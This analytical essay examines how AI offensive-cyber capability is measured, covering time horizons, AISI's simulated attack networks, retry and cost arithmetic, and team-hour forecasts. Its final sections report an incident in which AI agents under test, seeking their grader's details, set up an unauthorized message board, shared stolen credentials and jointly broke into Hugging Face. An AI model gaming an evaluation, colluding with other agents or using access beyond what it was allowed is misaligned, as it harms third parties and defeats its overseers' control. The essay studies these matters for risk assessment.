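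Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered them paid work on tasks matched to their skills. Specialists should finish faster than generalists, so the matching probably makes the tasks look somewhat shorter. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours.

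Task lengths can vary greatly depending on whose work is timed. In June 2025, Sean Peters, who later founded Lyptus, found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models, as he recalls in *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025). Many of the task lengths in that study came from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems that uses the fastest team's time for each problem. If a typical expert needs two hours and the winning team needs 20 minutes, an AI system that solves the problem gets credit for 20 minutes. Peters (2025) conceded that using the fastest times could be a significant reason the horizons were so much shorter than METR's for software.

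### Two simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges resemble a real intrusion more closely than its narrow tasks do. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. A later version of the model finished 6 of 10 runs.

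Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate well. Three successes are compatible with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with 26% to 88%, so luck could account for much of the apparent improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs, but AISI's later account reports 3 of 10.

Mythos Preview never failed a narrow task of 8 to 12 hours, but even its newer checkpoint failed four runs in ten on a 20-hour cyber range, with 40 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). The range's greater length might explain the failures, but so might the need to complete 32 steps in a row. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a system would need a 98.4% success rate on each step to finish 60% of its runs.

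On December 1, 2026, AISI published results for a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Its network has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and lacks the deliberately planted weak route they contained. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally restrict the models' help with hacking. The times and costs in the table come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

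| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve successes in 12 attempts are much stronger evidence than three in 10. A system with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20.

The hours in this table are the models' running time, so they don't give a time horizon. That would require an estimate of how long human experts need to break into Zero Energy. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the five months AISI spent building and securing the range can't replace this estimate, because building a network and attacking it are different jobs. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference precisely.

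GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which has a better-secured network than The Last Ones. The same model nearly completes The Last Ones, a 20-hour attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI thinks it might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, an evaluator who knew only its result on The Last Ones would have had little reason to expect it to fail every attempt at Zero Energy.

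### The inference from task length to intrusion

The tempting argument runs: this AI system can handle tasks of *N* hours, so it can carry out an intrusion of *N* hours. It needs at least five premises:

1. The system usually succeeds on test tasks that take an expert *N* hours.
2. An hour of expert work in the intrusion is about as hard for the system as an hour of expert work in the test.
3. The *N* hours cover the same stages in both cases.
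4. The victim's defenders don't make the job harder than the test was.
5. The system can join all the parts into one operation.

The test results support the first premise well for the best current systems and an *N* of up to 12. The ranges provide some direct evidence for the last premise, since a model has to plan and complete the whole chain by itself. Whether the other three hold depends on the intrusion.

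### Hours and difficulty

AISI warns that time horizons are inexact predictors because AI systems struggle with some tasks that people finish quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that on 54 hacking challenges, an AI agent called CAI was 799 times faster than human experts in the easiest category but only about as fast as they were at higher difficulties. Newer models are more capable, but this pattern is a reason for caution when comparing expert-hours with time horizons. An AI system may easily do twenty expert-hours of checking one machine after another but be unable to solve a single problem that would take an expert just as long.

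A range's total hours may also not show where a system fails. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint didn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The result therefore didn't measure its skill with industrial equipment. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* recommends that evaluators concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little more help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. For Cooling Tower, that would mean measuring the step where the model got stuck.

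The inference can also underestimate AI, because an intrusion may take far more hours in total than any single task in it. A system with a horizon of a few hours might do all 204 hours of work on Equifax's databases, one database at a time. It would still have to keep track of its findings and combine them, which could be a longer task than the work on any one database.

A risk model can also leave out hours. Murray and colleagues based theirs on AI systems' scores on two cyber benchmarks. Experts, and AI models simulating experts, translated those scores into effects on real attacks. This approach avoids assuming that equal hours mean equal difficulty, but it relies on the experts' judgment of what a benchmark score means for a real attack.

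### Access and defenders

In The Last Ones, the attacker already has access to the network, so the 20 hours leave out choosing a victim, preparing, and getting in. Zero Energy was supposed to be more demanding, but a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access than AISI intended. They had no login credentials but effectively started with a foothold. AISI plans to run separate tests that start outside and inside the network.

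When a test starts inside the network, how much the omitted break-in matters depends on the attacker. A ransomware group can buy access from a broker, so the test may leave out a step the group wouldn't do itself. A spy targeting one particular ministry may find no access for sale, and getting in could be most of the work.

The lack of defenders is the more serious objection. In The Last Ones, nobody responded to the attack and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching the network. It also had no cloud systems or real users and was smaller than most corporate networks, so the model had fewer ways in but also less to search. Neither range can show whether a model would go unnoticed for months, as human red teams sometimes do, or keep its access once defenders started trying to remove it.

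RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that tests of attack alone don't account for defenders' use of AI, so an increase in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't necessarily mean that attackers are gaining an advantage over defenders. More generally, the UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* says that tests in synthetic environments give a limited understanding of real-world use.

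But many real victims have weak defenses. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that attackers were using AI agents to exploit familiar weaknesses. An undefended range may be a fairly good model of a small company that has neglected its updates and has nobody watching its network at night, but it is a poor model of a large bank.

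### Token limits, averages and repeated attempts

Token limits in the tests make AI systems look weaker than they are. AISI limits each narrow task to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. In the Lyptus study, raising the limit from two million tokens to ten million lengthened GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. An attacker with money to spend has no reason to keep to these limits. AISI describes the Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling" for similar reasons.

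A horizon is also an average over tasks, so an 80% success rate could mean that the system has an 80% chance on every task, or that it always solves four tasks out of five and never solves the fifth. Repeated attempts help only in the first case. GPT-5.5 seems closer to the second on the longest tasks. It solved five of the six every time within the token limit, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. More attempts at the old limit might not have helped with the sixth.

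When failures are partly a matter of luck, attackers can try again. A full run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At that price and a success rate of 30%, attackers would spend an average of about $280 per success. Twenty hours of a human expert's time would cost $1,000 even at $50 an hour.

On a real network, however, a failed attempt may warn the victim. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *q* the chance that a failed attempt leads the defenders to shut the attackers out for good. If the attempts are independent and the attackers continue until they succeed or lose their access, the chance of eventual success is

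*p ÷ (p + (1 − p)q)*

With a success rate of 30% per attempt, this gives:

| Chance that a failure ends the operation | Chance of eventual success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 30% |

The top row is for a range without defenders, where retries cost only money. The bottom row is closer to an attack on an alert organization. Criminals who don't care which company they rob can still do well with a 30% success rate, because they can try a hundred companies and break into about 30. That rate would be a serious problem for a government that needs access to one particular target.

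### Team-hours and solo hours

AISI and Lyptus measure a task's length by the time one expert would need, while Dean's forecast uses the time a five-person team would need. The forecast defines an AI system's "hacking horizon" as the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at no more than the team's cost.

Dean derives the horizon from Cybench, where the fastest teams took between two minutes and 25 hours per problem. Competition problems always have a solution, but a team attacking a real target might have to try about five approaches before one worked, so Dean divides these times by five. A system that solved every Cybench problem, including the one that took 25 hours, would have a hacking horizon of five hours. The factor is a guess, but it is an explicit attempt to account for real attacks being harder than tests, which most comparisons ignore.

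Dean multiplies by five again, for the number of people, to convert the result into individual work. A five-hour horizon becomes 25 hours, or about three top hackers working an eight-hour day. Dean says this could be wrong in either direction. The fifth-best member of a team is less able than the best, and one person working for longer has more time for steps that depend on each other, but a team can divide the work and include specialists. Unsure how to model these effects, Dean assumes they cancel out.

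These two effects don't necessarily cancel out. In the earlier example, an intrusion that takes one person 60 hours takes five people 32 hours. The team spends 160 person-hours, well over twice the solo time, because it holds meetings and some members wait while others work. But if the job needs five specialties that no single person has mastered, one person could take far longer than 160 hours.

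Dean's conversion also doesn't account for a difference in reliability. The hacking horizon uses a 50% success rate, but a "top-hacker-equivalent" is supposed to complete 95% of the tasks that a human hacker could. The forecast's figures come from the hours alone and aren't reduced for the stricter standard, even though a system that fails half of its 25-hour tasks can't yet replace three reliable professionals.

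Dean forecast a hacking horizon of five hours for December 2026, which is difficult to check. On Dean's conversion, the 20 expert-hours of The Last Ones would be four hours for a team. AISI planted a route through the network, so Dean's discount for solvable problems would arguably reduce that to less than one hour. Zero Energy had no planted route and wouldn't need the discount, but it has no human completion time, so the Astra models' success there can't be converted into team-hours.

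### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this without being told to, while looking for information about how an automated scorer would grade their test. Staff from METR and Redwood Research investigated, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives enough dates and numbers to compare the agents' labor with that of human attackers.

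| July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8, evening | An agent starts a message board that OpenAI had not authorized |
| 10, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and shares them |
| 11, early morning | An agent finds a first weakness, and hundreds of others switch to the attack |
| 11, afternoon | The agents can run their own code on Hugging Face's servers and begin to spread |
| 12, morning | Many agents' runs have ended, including those of all the known coordinators |
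| 13, end of day | Activity on the board has fallen sharply |

About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The attack went from the first credentials to running code on the servers in roughly a day and a half. If all 700 had worked continuously from the morning of July 10 to the morning of July 12, they would have put in 33,600 agent-hours. The true figure must be much lower, since most joined on July 11. An average of 12 hours each would give 8,400 agent-hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person.

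People would not necessarily have needed 8,400 hours, because many agents probably did the same work. If 700 agents each spend ten minutes reading about one discovery, they use 117 agent-hours to learn what a lone expert would already know. The agents also sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the whole period. At one minute each, a person would need almost 1,200 hours to go through them, and a small human team would never have produced so many.

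The agents still coordinated well enough to be useful. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, around 10% of the board's total while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work to others. Black Basta's leader sent about 40% of the group's messages. Messages and assignments aren't equivalent, but the agents seem to have depended less on one manager than the ransomware group did. The agents also duplicated work and sometimes came into conflict.

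The attack grew out of research the agents did together. Wijk and colleagues judge that this research reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others. A time horizon measured on one agent at a time wouldn't reflect this cooperation, so it may understate what a large group can do.

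### What human-hours mean for parallel agents

No person worked on the Hugging Face attack, so strictly speaking it took zero expert-hours. Any larger figure would estimate how long skilled people would have needed to get the same result. Nobody has timed people on that job, and the time the agents took can't replace such a test.

A simple example shows how the quantities an evaluator might want differ. A hypothetical intrusion consists of 100 independent one-hour checks, followed by one indivisible ten-hour problem. One hundred agents are available, and each works at human speed.

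| Quantity | Hours | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-hours for the whole job | 110 | How much human labor the agents replace |
| Longest indivisible task | 10 | What to compare with one agent's time horizon |
| Elapsed time | 11 | How long defenders have to react |
| Agent-hours | 110 or more | What the attack costs to run |

A real intrusion would take longer than 11 hours if it included any waiting that speed can't remove.

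Agent-hours exceed 110 if several agents repeat the same check to confirm the result. This duplication may be worth paying for, as long as the extra activity doesn't alert the defenders. The median costs and times for Zero Energy work out to $10 or $11 per hour of running time, so even 8,400 agent-hours would cost about $90,000, well within RAND's $1 million budget for a cybercrime syndicate.
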